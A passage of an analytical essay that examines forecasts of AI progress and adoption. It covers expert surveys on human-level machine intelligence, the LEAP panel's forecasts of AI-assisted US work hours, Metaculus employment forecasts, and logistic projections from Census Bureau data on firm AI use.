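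Each round reached different people, however, so part of any change could come from who happened to answer. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey from late 2019, tried to avoid this by going back to some of the 2016 respondents. Their combined date moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that the change was not statistically significant. The 2023 shift is more believable because thousands of people took part and many of the other forecasts moved the same way.

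The 50% date alone also leaves out the chance that researchers gave to much earlier dates. In 2023 they gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. If 2027 ends without it, that forecast will have a Brier score of 0.01, where 0 is perfect, and it would be unfair to treat it as a failed prediction that HLMI would arrive by then.

### How the wording changes the answer

A survey can ask for a forecast by naming a probability and asking for the year ("When will the chance reach 50%?") or by naming a year and asking for the probability ("How likely is this within 20 years?"). AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used both methods.

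People tend to imply later dates when asked for the probability by a given year than when asked for the year that matches a given probability, although a perfectly consistent forecaster's answers would agree. For example, a researcher might answer "2045" when asked for the even-odds year, but give only 35% when asked for the chance by 2045. Perhaps people asked for a year name one they can imagine, while people asked for a probability express doubt by giving a low number. AI Impacts uses answers to both questions, so its published dates depend partly on how it combines them.

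Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the forecasts far more. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the even-odds date in the latest round was 2098, 56 years later than the date for HLMI. The gap was 69 years in 2023. In the first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers gave even odds of machines outperforming people at all tasks within 45 years and of all jobs being automated within 120 years.

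These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Full automation of occupations should therefore become feasible no later than HLMI, and a group that gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 should give full automation at least a 50% chance by the same year.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results, TheZvi calls the 56-year gap the weirdest part of the exercise. He asks whether the researchers really expect to have AI that does everything better than people, including AI research, and then leave it largely idle for generations. Their answers don't quite imply that, because the second question is also about what machines *could* do. The gap is therefore an inconsistency about feasibility rather than a deployment lag.

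Grace's team says the reason for the gap is unclear, though differences in definition and wording may contribute. Respondents may take "every task" to mean a general level of ability, which they judge from AI's recent progress. "Every occupation" may lead them to think of the hardest job to automate, such as surgeon or priest, and give a date for that.

The gap between the task and occupation dates has appeared in surveys of 352 people and of 2,778, so a larger sample would not solve the problem. There is also no obvious reason to prefer the earlier date. Someone could correctly quote the same survey as giving 2042, to make AI sound imminent, or 2098, to make it sound remote. The occupation dates are also less stable. They moved about 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, while the date for tasks stayed almost the same.

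### Why 2042 is not a date for wide use

The question tells respondents to disregard adoption, so their answers do not include the time organisations will take to buy AI systems, test them, change their procedures or persuade staff to trust them. It also excludes some of the main obstacles to using AI in management and war. Kazakh law, for example, allows only humans to be company directors, just as courts allow only humans to serve on juries, so a machine could meet the definition of HLMI and still be legally barred from being a director.

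Wide use could plausibly come before or after 2042. An AI adviser needs to be good enough at one task, not better than people at all of them. In the 1980s, Digital Equipment Corporation used XCON, a program that could do nothing else, to configure nearly all its computers. Advisers could be common in most companies and military headquarters decades before HLMI, and agents might still be rare in some of them decades after it.

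Requiring machines to be cheaper brings the definition a little closer to deployment, since companies are more likely to use a machine that saves money. But companies short of computing power might still leave some of the work to people, according to Simon's argument about comparative advantage.

*My AI Opinions*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by the blogger Scott Alexander, forecasts separately when AI will be able to do most knowledge work and how long it will then take to be widely used. Alexander defines AGI as AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks the "diffusion gap", the time from AGI until AI actually *does* half of those jobs, has a 25% chance of being under three years and a 50% chance of being under ten.

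Adding the two medians gives about 2044 for AI doing half of knowledge work, ten years after it could do nearly all of it, though the sum of two medians is only a rough guide to the median of the total. The delay has a more striking effect on early dates. If the two parts are independent, the chance of getting AGI by 2027 and a gap under three years is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. A few other combinations would also bring wide use by 2030, so the full chance is somewhat higher, but quoting only his 25% for AGI by 2027 would give a very different impression of how widely offices will use AI in 2030.

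Alexander bases the ten years on the personal computer, which by his account took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most. He expects AI to spread faster because AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer makers' did at the same stage. This only weakly supports a shorter gap, because revenue can grow quickly when a few customers spend heavily, while reaching half of knowledge work would require adoption by many firms that have barely started using AI. His estimate has the advantage of addressing use, but it is one person's, whereas AI Impacts has hundreds or thousands of answers.

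### The record of earlier predictions

No one can check the 2042 forecast yet, but older predictions offer some evidence about how well people date human-level AI. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled people at a lecture series in London, and most said it was at least 50 years away. They were right, since 2022 passed without it, and they did much better than Simon, who in 1965 had expected machines to be capable of all human work within 20 years. But "at least 50 years" includes every date from 2022 on, so the answer shows that they judged the difficulty of the problem well, not that they could name the year.

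In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Both experts and non-experts most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala could not tell the experts' predictions apart from the non-experts' or from earlier ones that had already failed.

A date about 20 years away is convenient for a forecaster because it is near enough to interest an audience but far enough away that few people will remember to check it. The current survey dates are about that far off, with 2042 falling about 18 years after the researchers answered. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the researchers just picked a convenient date. If people always said "20 years from now", their predicted date would move a year later every year. The date in AI Impacts' surveys barely changed for six years and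 then moved earlier, which looks more like a response to events.

In Walsh's 2017 survey, specialists in AI and robotics typically gave dates decades later than readers of an online article about a poker-playing program did. This contrasts with Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts and non-experts agree. Armstrong and Sotala used predictions that people had chosen to make, whereas Walsh put the same question to whole groups. Experts who volunteer a date in public may be unusually excited about AI. If so, a survey is a better guide to what experts in general believe.

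Narrower forecasts are easier to check because their dates come sooner. The 2016 survey asked about 32 milestones and some occupations. Researchers gave even odds that AI would match people at writing high-school essays by 2026 and at driving trucks by 2027. Language models were writing good school essays by 2023, about three years earlier than forecast. This doesn't by itself make the forecast bad, because if forecasters are well calibrated, about half of all events should happen before their even-odds dates. Only the results for many milestones could show that researchers' dates were systematically too late.

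Accuracy about the near future may also not show whose long-term forecasts to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a different survey, which asked people to predict AI results for 2025. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so their short-term scores gave almost no help in choosing between the two groups. The same could be true of the scored panels that now forecast AI use at work.

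### Hinton's prediction about radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind most current AI, made the best-known prediction by an AI researcher about a single profession. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

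Hinton's ten-year forecast period ends in 2026, and hospitals are still training and hiring radiologists. His advice was therefore wrong, at least for people who were choosing a career in 2016. His forecast of accuracy is harder to judge because he didn't specify which scans or which radiologists he meant. A program can beat most doctors at finding one disease in one type of image and be useless for other diseases or types of image.

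Even a correct forecast of accuracy would not have justified the advice. In hospitals, the software usually works as an AI adviser that marks suspicious areas or moves urgent scans up the queue, while a radiologist remains responsible for the report. Radiologists also choose which scan to do, carry out procedures and discuss results with other doctors. In an invented example, if radiologists spend 40% of their time reading images and software halves that, each saves 20% of the working week. If the number of patients then rises by 25%, the hospital needs the same number of radiologists as before.

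Hinton inferred how many doctors hospitals would need from what a machine could do with an image, without addressing the steps in between. Simon had warned in 1960 that what a machine can do is no evidence of how many workers will be needed.

### A canvass about control of decisions by 2035

A 2023 canvass by the Pew Research Center and Elon University dealt more directly with decisions. It asked experts whether, by 2035, AI systems would be designed so that people could easily control most decisions made with the help of technology. Respondents chose yes or no and could explain why.

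As with the World Economic Forum's survey, the share who say no is not the probability that people will lack control. Suppose that 60 of 100 experts answer no, but each sees only a 55% chance that people will lack control, while the other 40 answer yes and put that chance at 5%. The average probability is 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 5% = 35%, so a majority has predicted an outcome that the group, on average, considers unlikely.

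A canvass also collects views from invited people who choose to respond, not from a random sample, so even the share may not hold for experts in general. The words "easily" and "most" are open to interpretation. In 2035, experts who count every small automated decision could reasonably disagree with those who count only the important ones.

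## Forecasting panels on AI at work by 2030

Scored panels ask about quantities that someone already measures. This avoids questions whose answers experts could still dispute in 2035, such as whether people "easily" control "most" decisions. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, expected generative AI to assist in 8% of US work hours in 2027 and 18% in 2030.

### How LEAP collects its forecasts

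According to Murphy and colleagues, the 339 experts in LEAP's first three rounds were 119 AI policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also take part. Each monthly round has five or six questions, and participants explain their answers in writing. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a first-round question, about AI's effect on society by 2040, for the first time.

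The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys and gives prizes for accuracy. It calculates the prizes with rules that, like the Brier score, reward people for stating what they believe. Most earlier surveys of AI researchers paid nothing or paid people the same regardless of accuracy. But the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, or seven to nine minutes a question, which isn't long for a forecast about 2030. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

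The people who joined differed somewhat from those the institute invited. About 28% of those who joined had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which risks from AI are a common concern, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of the top AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues corrected for these differences by giving some answers more weight, and the results hardly changed. But weighting can't correct for differences within a group, for example if the AI company employees who find time for surveys expect slower progress than their busier colleagues.

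Dropouts could also affect comparisons between rounds. The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds, but by only 4% between the second and third.

### The forecast for work hours

The answer to the question about work hours will come from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis survey run by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming. They estimated that generative AI assisted in between 1% and 5% of US work hours and saved workers time equal to 1.4% of all hours. If a later edition gives a range, the institute will take the midpoint. If neither their survey nor a similar study is available, the panel will estimate the figure itself.

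The median of 18% for 2030 conceals a wide spread.

| Forecasts for 2030 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different experts' middle forecasts | 9% | 18% | 30% |
| The median expert's own range | 9% | 18% | 28% |
| Both kinds of uncertainty combined | 7.3% | Not given | 34.6% |

The first row shows how much the experts disagree. A quarter of them gave a middle forecast of 9% or less, and a quarter gave 30% or more. The second row shows how unsure a typical expert is, who gives a 25% chance that the share will be below 9% and a 25% chance that it will be above 28%. For the third row, Murphy and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each expert's answers and combined the curves.

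Superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts', while the median member of the public expected only 10%. The most optimistic tenth of the experts expected more than 40%, so at most one expert in ten thought AI was more likely than not to assist in half of work hours by 2030. The play-money market on *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030* showed a 20% chance of an outcome outside its listed options, which run up to 50%. Very little play money was at stake, so this figure may reflect only a few people's views.

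### A starting figure that was too low

The experts made these forecasts after seeing a starting figure that was probably too low. The institute told them that generative AI had assisted in 2.0% of work hours in September 2024. It called this the average of a range from 1.3% to 5.4%, although the midpoint of that range is 3.35%. The 2.0% came from an earlier version of the economists' paper. A later version gives a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use its midpoint, 4.1%, as the figure for November 2024.

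The median expert had forecast 4% for December 2025. On the revised figures, AI had already reached that level 13 months earlier.

How this affects the 18% forecast is unclear. Some experts may have reasoned that use would grow ninefold from 2%, and ninefold growth from 4.1% would give 37%. Others may have estimated how much of people's work AI could usefully help with by 2030, in which case the starting figure would hardly change their forecast.

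The revision also changes the growth rates that the forecasts imply. Starting from 2% in September 2024, use would have to grow by about 74% a year to reach 4%, then by 41% a year to reach 8% and 31% a year to reach 18%. Starting from 4.1% in November 2024, it would have to grow by only 24% a year to reach 8% at the end of 2027, but then by 31% a year to reach 18%. On a standard S-shaped adoption curve, the percentage growth rate falls over time, so either the 2027 forecast looks too low or the 2030 forecast looks too high.

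The measurement is imprecise. The top of the revised range is about four times the bottom, and the experts expect use to grow by about the same factor between 2024 and 2030. A change in how the economists convert workers' answers into hours could therefore move the result as much as several years of real adoption would.

The economists have run their survey every quarter since August 2024, according to *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025). They also publish a tracker through Harvard Kennedy School's *Generative AI Usage at Work and Home*. The tracker's adoption rates count people who use generative AI, not the hours they spend using it, so the rates can't be compared directly with the 18% forecast.

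### What the panel thinks is slowing adoption

In LEAP's second round, the panellists listed technical barriers to the use of AI, such as invented facts, unpredictable behaviour and a shortage of good data in specialised industries. They also said that a company may have to redesign its procedures and computer systems before AI is of much use, and that the employees responsible for the redesign may fear losing their jobs because of it. Other barriers they mentioned were unclear regulations, high costs and a lack of people with the right skills.

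Gill found similar managerial causes when he asked why companies had abandoned their expert systems in the 1980s and early 1990s. If the panellists are right, better models will remove only some of the barriers. At the end of 2030, the institute will ask the panel which barriers slowed adoption, relative to what people expected in 2025.

### What the measure leaves out

A share of work hours doesn't show whether AI influenced any decisions. If a purchasing manager spends an hour polishing a letter with a chatbot, the whole hour counts. If she then spends two minutes asking it which of two suppliers to drop, and follows its advice, that adds only two minutes. The 18% forecast therefore includes time spent getting advice from AI, but also a great deal of drafting and searching.

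The measure works even less well for AI agents. Suppose a company's staff work 100 hours a week and AI assists in 20 of them. The company then hands 10 of those 20 hours of work to an agent that needs no help. AI now assists in 10 of the remaining 90 hours, so the share falls from 20% to 11% even though AI does more of the company's work than before. If agents spread quickly, the share could stay below 18% because companies had handed more work to AI than the experts expected.

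Workers may also use AI without noticing. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* point out that some people think of AI only as chatbots and overlook the AI in their everyday software.

Counting AI use by task would be more informative about decisions. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) links workers' use of generative AI to detailed occupations and tasks. Such data could show whether managers use AI to choose between options or mainly to write up choices they have already made, if the task descriptions distinguish the two.

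Two of LEAP's other questions are more closely related to agents. In one, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030. A driverless taxi makes its own driving decisions, so this is a forecast of how widely companies will use one kind of agent. The experts were very unsure, and the middle half of their combined forecast runs from 6.9% to 46.2%.

The other question concerned companies with five or fewer full-time employees. The median expert gave even odds that at least three such companies would report valuations of $10 billion or more by the end of 2032, while superforecasters said 2033. A company with so few employees would presumably have to leave most of its routine decisions to software or outside contractors. But three companies would be early examples, too few to count as wide use.

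### How economic effects depend on AI progress

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked people what they expected for the US economy under different assumptions about AI. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete. About 2.5% of the 4,866 experts contacted were in the final sample, compared with about 10% who replied to AI Impacts.

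Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all jobs that would take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, AI in the rapid scenario could run a business as well as a competent chief executive.

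These scenarios describe what AI could feasibly do. Respondents knew that regulation, social norms or difficulties in fitting AI into existing work could delay its use. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance of best matching reality in 2030, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

| Median economist's forecast | Recent level | 2030 | 2030, rapid progress | 2050 | 2050, rapid progress |
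|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth (five-year average) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Share of adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 61% | About 59% | 58.3% | 55% |

The economists expected AI to become much more capable by 2030, but they expected the economy to grow at almost its present rate. Their most common explanation was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They pointed out that electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Some also expected trade wars, an ageing population or shortages of energy and chips to offset part of the gains from AI.

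The growth forecast depends little on the odds of rapid progress. Forecast growth is 3.3% in the rapid scenario, which has a 14% chance, and 2.5% overall, so growth in the other two scenarios must average about 2.4%. Doubling the chance of rapid progress to 28% would raise the overall forecast only from 2.5% to about 2.6%. These calculations are approximate because they treat the economists' medians as averages.

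Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about the long-run effects mostly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they have different beliefs about how fast AI will improve. Two economists could therefore agree that AI will be able to do a chief executive's job in 2030 and still disagree about how many companies would let it.

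Millions of people could consult AI advisers every day without raising economic growth much. If generative AI saves 1.4% of work hours, companies turn all of that time into extra output, and the gain builds up over five years, annual growth rises by less than 0.3 percentage points. These economic forecasts therefore can't replace a forecast of how widely AI will be used.

### Why LEAP's 23% is not a probability

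LEAP has its own slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, and its figures of 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress are expected shares of the panel's votes. Critics pointed out that an expert who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario gives the same answer as one who is 99% sure of it.

An expert's forecast of a scenario's vote share can equal the probability they give that scenario, but it doesn't always. If everyone will agree in 2030 about which scenario came true, the rapid one will get either all the votes or none, so an expert who gives it a 23% chance will expect it to get 23% of the votes on average. If the evidence will be ambiguous, an expert might instead be certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario and most of the rest will choose the moderate one. That expert would also answer 23%, while giving the rapid scenario no chance of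 winning the vote.

The institute has corrected its report, but the correction can't supply probabilities that LEAP didn't ask for. Karger and colleagues did ask for them, so comparing their 14% with LEAP's 23% doesn't show that the panel is more optimistic about AI than economists are. The 14% is the chance that the rapid scenario will be the closest of the three to what happens, not the chance that everything in it will happen. If AI could run companies by 2030 but robots were still clumsy, the rapid scenario might still be the best match.

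### Employment forecasts on Metaculus

Anyone can make forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines them into a median weighted toward recent forecasts. Five forecasters with strong records also explain their reasoning. The latest median forecasts are that US employment will be 1% above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5% below it in 2030 and 4% below it in 2035.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment growth of about 3% over the next decade. Metaculus treats this as a rough guide to growth if AI has little effect, which would put AI's effect by 2035 at about seven percentage points. Some of the difference could have other causes, such as a recession. To separate these from the effect of AI, Metaculus has also asked what would happen to employment if AI stopped improving at its 2026 level, and says it will publish the comparison later.

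The forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are close to zero partly because the forecasters expect companies to adopt AI slowly. One expects new companies built around AI to take several years to displace older ones. This forecaster gives the example of photo processing, where the number of workers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, although the technology was already practically obsolete. Another thinks many jobs will survive until 2030 because they include at least one step that still needs a person.

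Employment is only loosely related to AI's role in decisions, because a company could have AI advise on every purchase and hire without dismissing anyone. Figures on use are more informative. Metaculus reports that 15% of US workers used AI daily in May 2026. Allen's figure for late 2025 was 12%, but it covers only generative AI and may come from a different survey, so the difference doesn't necessarily show growth.

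### How accurate the panels have been

LEAP's experts have already underestimated AI on at least one measure of its abilities. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already solved 33% by the time the institute published these forecasts.

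That error may be smaller than it looks. A reader noted under the announcement that the test had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 14% would be about two problems, so solving three more was enough to reach the 2030 forecast years early.

In the institute's 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and specialists also underestimated progress on three other tests, of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY). Most superforecasters earned their title by predicting geopolitical events, and that skill evidently didn't keep them from underestimating AI.

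LEAP's forecasts of AI use at work are not necessarily too low as well. A test score depends only on the model, while the share of work hours in which people use AI also depends on managers, lawyers and the staff who have to change their habits. If the experts underestimate how fast models improve but overestimate how fast companies change, the two errors could partly cancel out.

The best evidence on use so far is the 4% forecast for December 2025, which was probably too low, like the forecasts of test scores. But the experts were given a starting figure about half the revised one, so the error may be due more to that figure than to their judgement of AI. The 8% forecast for 2027 will be a better test, provided the economists don't change their method again.

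## Projecting adoption from surveys of US firms

LEAP's forecasts depend on what its members think companies will do. Another way to forecast adoption is to extend the trend in survey data. The US Census Bureau publishes the percentage of US firms that use AI every two weeks. If the trend in its latest figures continues, half of firms will use AI by about the middle of 2029, but small changes in the data or the assumptions move that date by a year or more.

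### The Census Bureau's question

The U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey goes to about 200,000 businesses each round. The programmer Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the bureau rotates through a sample of 1.2 million, so each business gets the survey once every twelve weeks. Successive rounds therefore reach different businesses, and the share reporting AI use can change even if no firm changes what it does. Answering is voluntary, according to the bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)*, so the share could also be wrong if firms that use AI are more or less willing to reply than others.

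Firms report whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025, the question covered only AI used in producing goods or services, but it now covers AI used in any business function. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group gives the example of a firm that uses AI only to automate customer service. Such a firm could reasonably have answered no to the old question but should answer yes to the new one.

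The share was 3.7% when the bureau first asked in September 2023 (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026) and about 10% two years later. The new wording raised it to about 18% in November 2025. It reached 19.8% by the start of May 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026), about 22% in July, and 24.6% by mid-October (IBTimes UK, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*).

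### Extending the trend with a logistic curve

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again when few potential users remain. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, follows this pattern. If p is the share of firms that use AI, the curve rises at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), which is small when p is near 0 or 1 and largest when p is 0.5.

The calculation is easier with the odds, p/(1 − p), which are the number of firms that use AI for each firm that does not. On a logistic curve, the odds grow by the same percentage every month, so their natural logarithm, ln(p/(1 − p)), rises in a straight line that can be drawn from two measurements.

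In November 2025 the share of firms using AI was 18%, so the odds were 0.18/0.82 = 0.220 and their logarithm was −1.516. In July 2026 the share was 22%, the odds were 0.282 and the logarithm was −1.266. The logarithm rose by 0.251 in eight months, or 0.0313 a month. When half of firms use AI, the odds are 1 and the logarithm is 0, so the logarithm must rise another 1.266. At 0.0313 a month, that would take about 40 months, until the end of 2029. When 80% of firms use AI, the odds are 4 and the logarithm is 1.386, which it would reach at the same rate in the summer of 2033.

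The projected date depends on the choice of curve. A straight line rising by half a percentage point a month, the average increase over those eight months, would not reach 50% until March 2031.

The result also depends heavily on the second measurement. If the true share in July was 21%, the projection reaches half of firms by early 2031, and if it was 23%, by early 2029. An error of one percentage point either way therefore produces a two-year range, because the projection extends eight months of data over several years.

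The calculation so far assumes that every firm will eventually use AI, but some may never have a reason to. In retail, for example, only about 14% of businesses were using AI in May 2026, and about 17% expected to within six months. If use levels off at 60% of firms, ln(p/(0.6 − p)) is what rises in a straight line. The 50% date then moves to spring 2031, and use never reaches 80%.

Current data are not enough to determine whether there is such a limit. The curve that levels off at 60% and the one that rises to 100% both pass through 18% and 22%, and by July 2027 they are only about half a percentage point apart, at 28.6% and 29.1%. That gap is probably smaller than the survey's uncertainty.

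### Recalculating with the October figure

The October share of 24.6% is about a point higher than either curve projected, so the forecast dates move earlier. All the projections below start from 18% in November 2025.

| Latest share used | Eventual limit | Half of firms | 80% of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% in July 2026 | 100% | End of 2029 | Summer 2033 |
| 21% in July 2026 | 100% | Early 2031 | End of 2035 |
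| 23% in July 2026 | 100% | Early 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 22% in July 2026 | 60% | Spring 2031 | Never |
| 24.6% in October 2026 | 100% | May 2029 | Summer 2032 |
| 24.6% in October 2026 | 60% | Summer 2030 | Never |

The May 2029 estimate is less precise than it looks because the logarithm of the odds has not risen at a steady rate. It rose by 0.12 between November and the start of May, then by 0.28 in the next five and a half months. Half of firms will use AI by early 2031 if the slower pace returns, or by August 2028 if the faster pace continues.

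Small firms probably account for much of the acceleration. The Census Bureau found no significant change in AI use between December and May among firms with fewer than 20 employees, and fewer than 20% of those with one to four employees used AI. By October, the average for firms with one to four employees over six survey rounds was 23.3%.

The round that ended on 1 November gave a newer figure, 24.2%, but the bureau had changed the question again. A presidential order of 29 September told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". From 19 October the bureau asked firms whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", adding that people formerly called it AI, and gave new examples such as pricing and customer-service agents.

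The share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while "no" fell from 65.8% to 61.9%. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. The drop to 24.2% is therefore poor evidence that firms were giving up AI. IBTimes UK points out that nobody has established whether the new name caused the uncertainty. Using 24.2% instead would delay the projected date of 50% adoption by about three months.

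Treating answers to the old and new questions as one series would cause a much larger error. A logistic curve through the old question's 10% in September 2025 and the new question's 18% in November would have reached 50% in April 2026.

Extrapolating the old question's rise from 3.7% to 10% in two years gives 50% adoption around November 2029. That is close to the dates from the new question, but the agreement offers limited reassurance because fewer firms qualify under the old question's narrower wording, so adoption by that measure should take longer to reach 50%.

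The old series also shows that a few months of data can mislead. In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reported that the share of US employees using AI at work, estimated from the Census survey, had fallen by a percentage point to 11%. The fall was sharpest at firms with more than 250 employees. But Willison's six-round averages for the new question show use among firms of at least that size rising from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. Either the decline was brief, or large firms were finding uses for AI that the old question didn't cover.

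### Firms' own forecasts, six months ahead

The bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% said they did, and by the end of June the share actually using it was in line with that, according to Allen's note for the Federal Reserve.

*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares firms' expected and actual use of AI from 2023 to 2026. At first, firms adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and recently at about the expected rate. The technology news site TechInformed gives some of the figures. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

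The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that firms' average forecast was within two percentage points of actual use. Always predicting no change would have been about as accurate, because use rose by only about 1.6 points every six months on the old question. Firms did better than that in their late 2025 forecast, which missed by about one point when predicting no change from 18% would have missed by about three.

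Firms' forecasts have since been too low. Between mid-December and early May, the share that expected to use AI within six months stayed between 20% and 23%. The mid-April forecast was for mid-October, when 24.6% of firms used AI, so it was at least 1.6 points too low.

The total can also be correct even when many individual firms' forecasts are wrong. If 3% of firms plan to adopt AI and don't, while another 3% adopt it without having planned to, the errors cancel out. These errors matter little for forecasting the national share, but they make a single company's plan a weaker guide to what it will do.

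Accurate six-month forecasts are also of limited help in predicting when half of all firms will use AI. An error of one percentage point is small in a forecast for next spring, but the table above shows that the same error in a starting figure can move the 50% date by more than a year.

### From any use to use in decisions

A count of firms mostly reflects small businesses, which are behind large ones in adopting AI. If AI use at firms with 250 or more employees keeps growing as it has since February, it will reach 50% of them in the first half of 2027, about two years before it reaches 50% of all firms.

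Weighting firms by employees also brings the date forward. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the weighted share of firms using AI at 32%. If the odds grow from there at the same rate as for all firms, by about autumn 2027 half of US employees will work at a firm that uses AI. But most of them could still be at firms where only a few people use it.

Surveys of executives give much higher shares. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and found that 69% of firms used AI. The US figure was 78%, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research article *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. This is probably the figure that Allen compares with the Census Bureau's 18%.

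The same executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Executives make many of the decisions that Simon and Leavitt wrote about, so their hours of use are a more relevant measure than the share of firms using AI, although an executive can get advice on an important decision in a few minutes. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% in the next three.

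The Census Bureau's figures on employment are similar. In the winter of 2023–24, 94.6% of firms reported that AI had not changed their number of employees in the previous six months. Two years later, 95.7% reported no change, although many more firms were using AI by then.

Workers who use AI don't necessarily use it often. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 24% of people who used AI at work had used it every day in the previous week, and 30% had not used it at all that week.

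The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. Respondents described their own employers, and 36% worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, so the result is not an estimate of the share of all firms that regularly use AI.

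McKinsey's figures on AI agents are more informative. *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, or expanding their use beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. Around 620 respondents worked for organisations of that size, so the 13-point rise is probably not due to chance, though the mix of respondents may have changed between the two years. If adoption follows a logistic curve, half of these companies would be scaling agents by early 2027.

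But the share of respondents reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. Perhaps the benefits take more than a year to appear, or companies are starting with tasks that matter little to profits, such as resetting employees' passwords. A company that hands only such tasks to agents still counts as scaling them, so the 40% figure is weak evidence of whether agents will make 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, as Gartner forecasts.

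Payment records are a check on what firms report. Ramp, a company that processes business spending, found that 55.9% of businesses in its sample paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, according to Benaich. That is more than twice the Census share, but Ramp's customers are not a random sample of US firms. Payment records also leave out free tools and include subscriptions that nobody uses.

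The closest evidence on decisions comes from a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business owners who had completed its training programme. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI in August 2026, up from 56% in 2024. Among AI users, the share using it for financial analysis and business planning rose from 18% to 42%, or from about 10% to 36% of all owners surveyed.

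These owners had chosen to take a business course and were probably more open to new tools than most. Only 18% of the AI users among them had fully integrated it into their core operations. Still, the figures suggest that the use of AI is spreading from writing advertisements to helping with plans and budgets. Over the same two years, the share of AI users who had it write marketing material fell from 74% to 65%.

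## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

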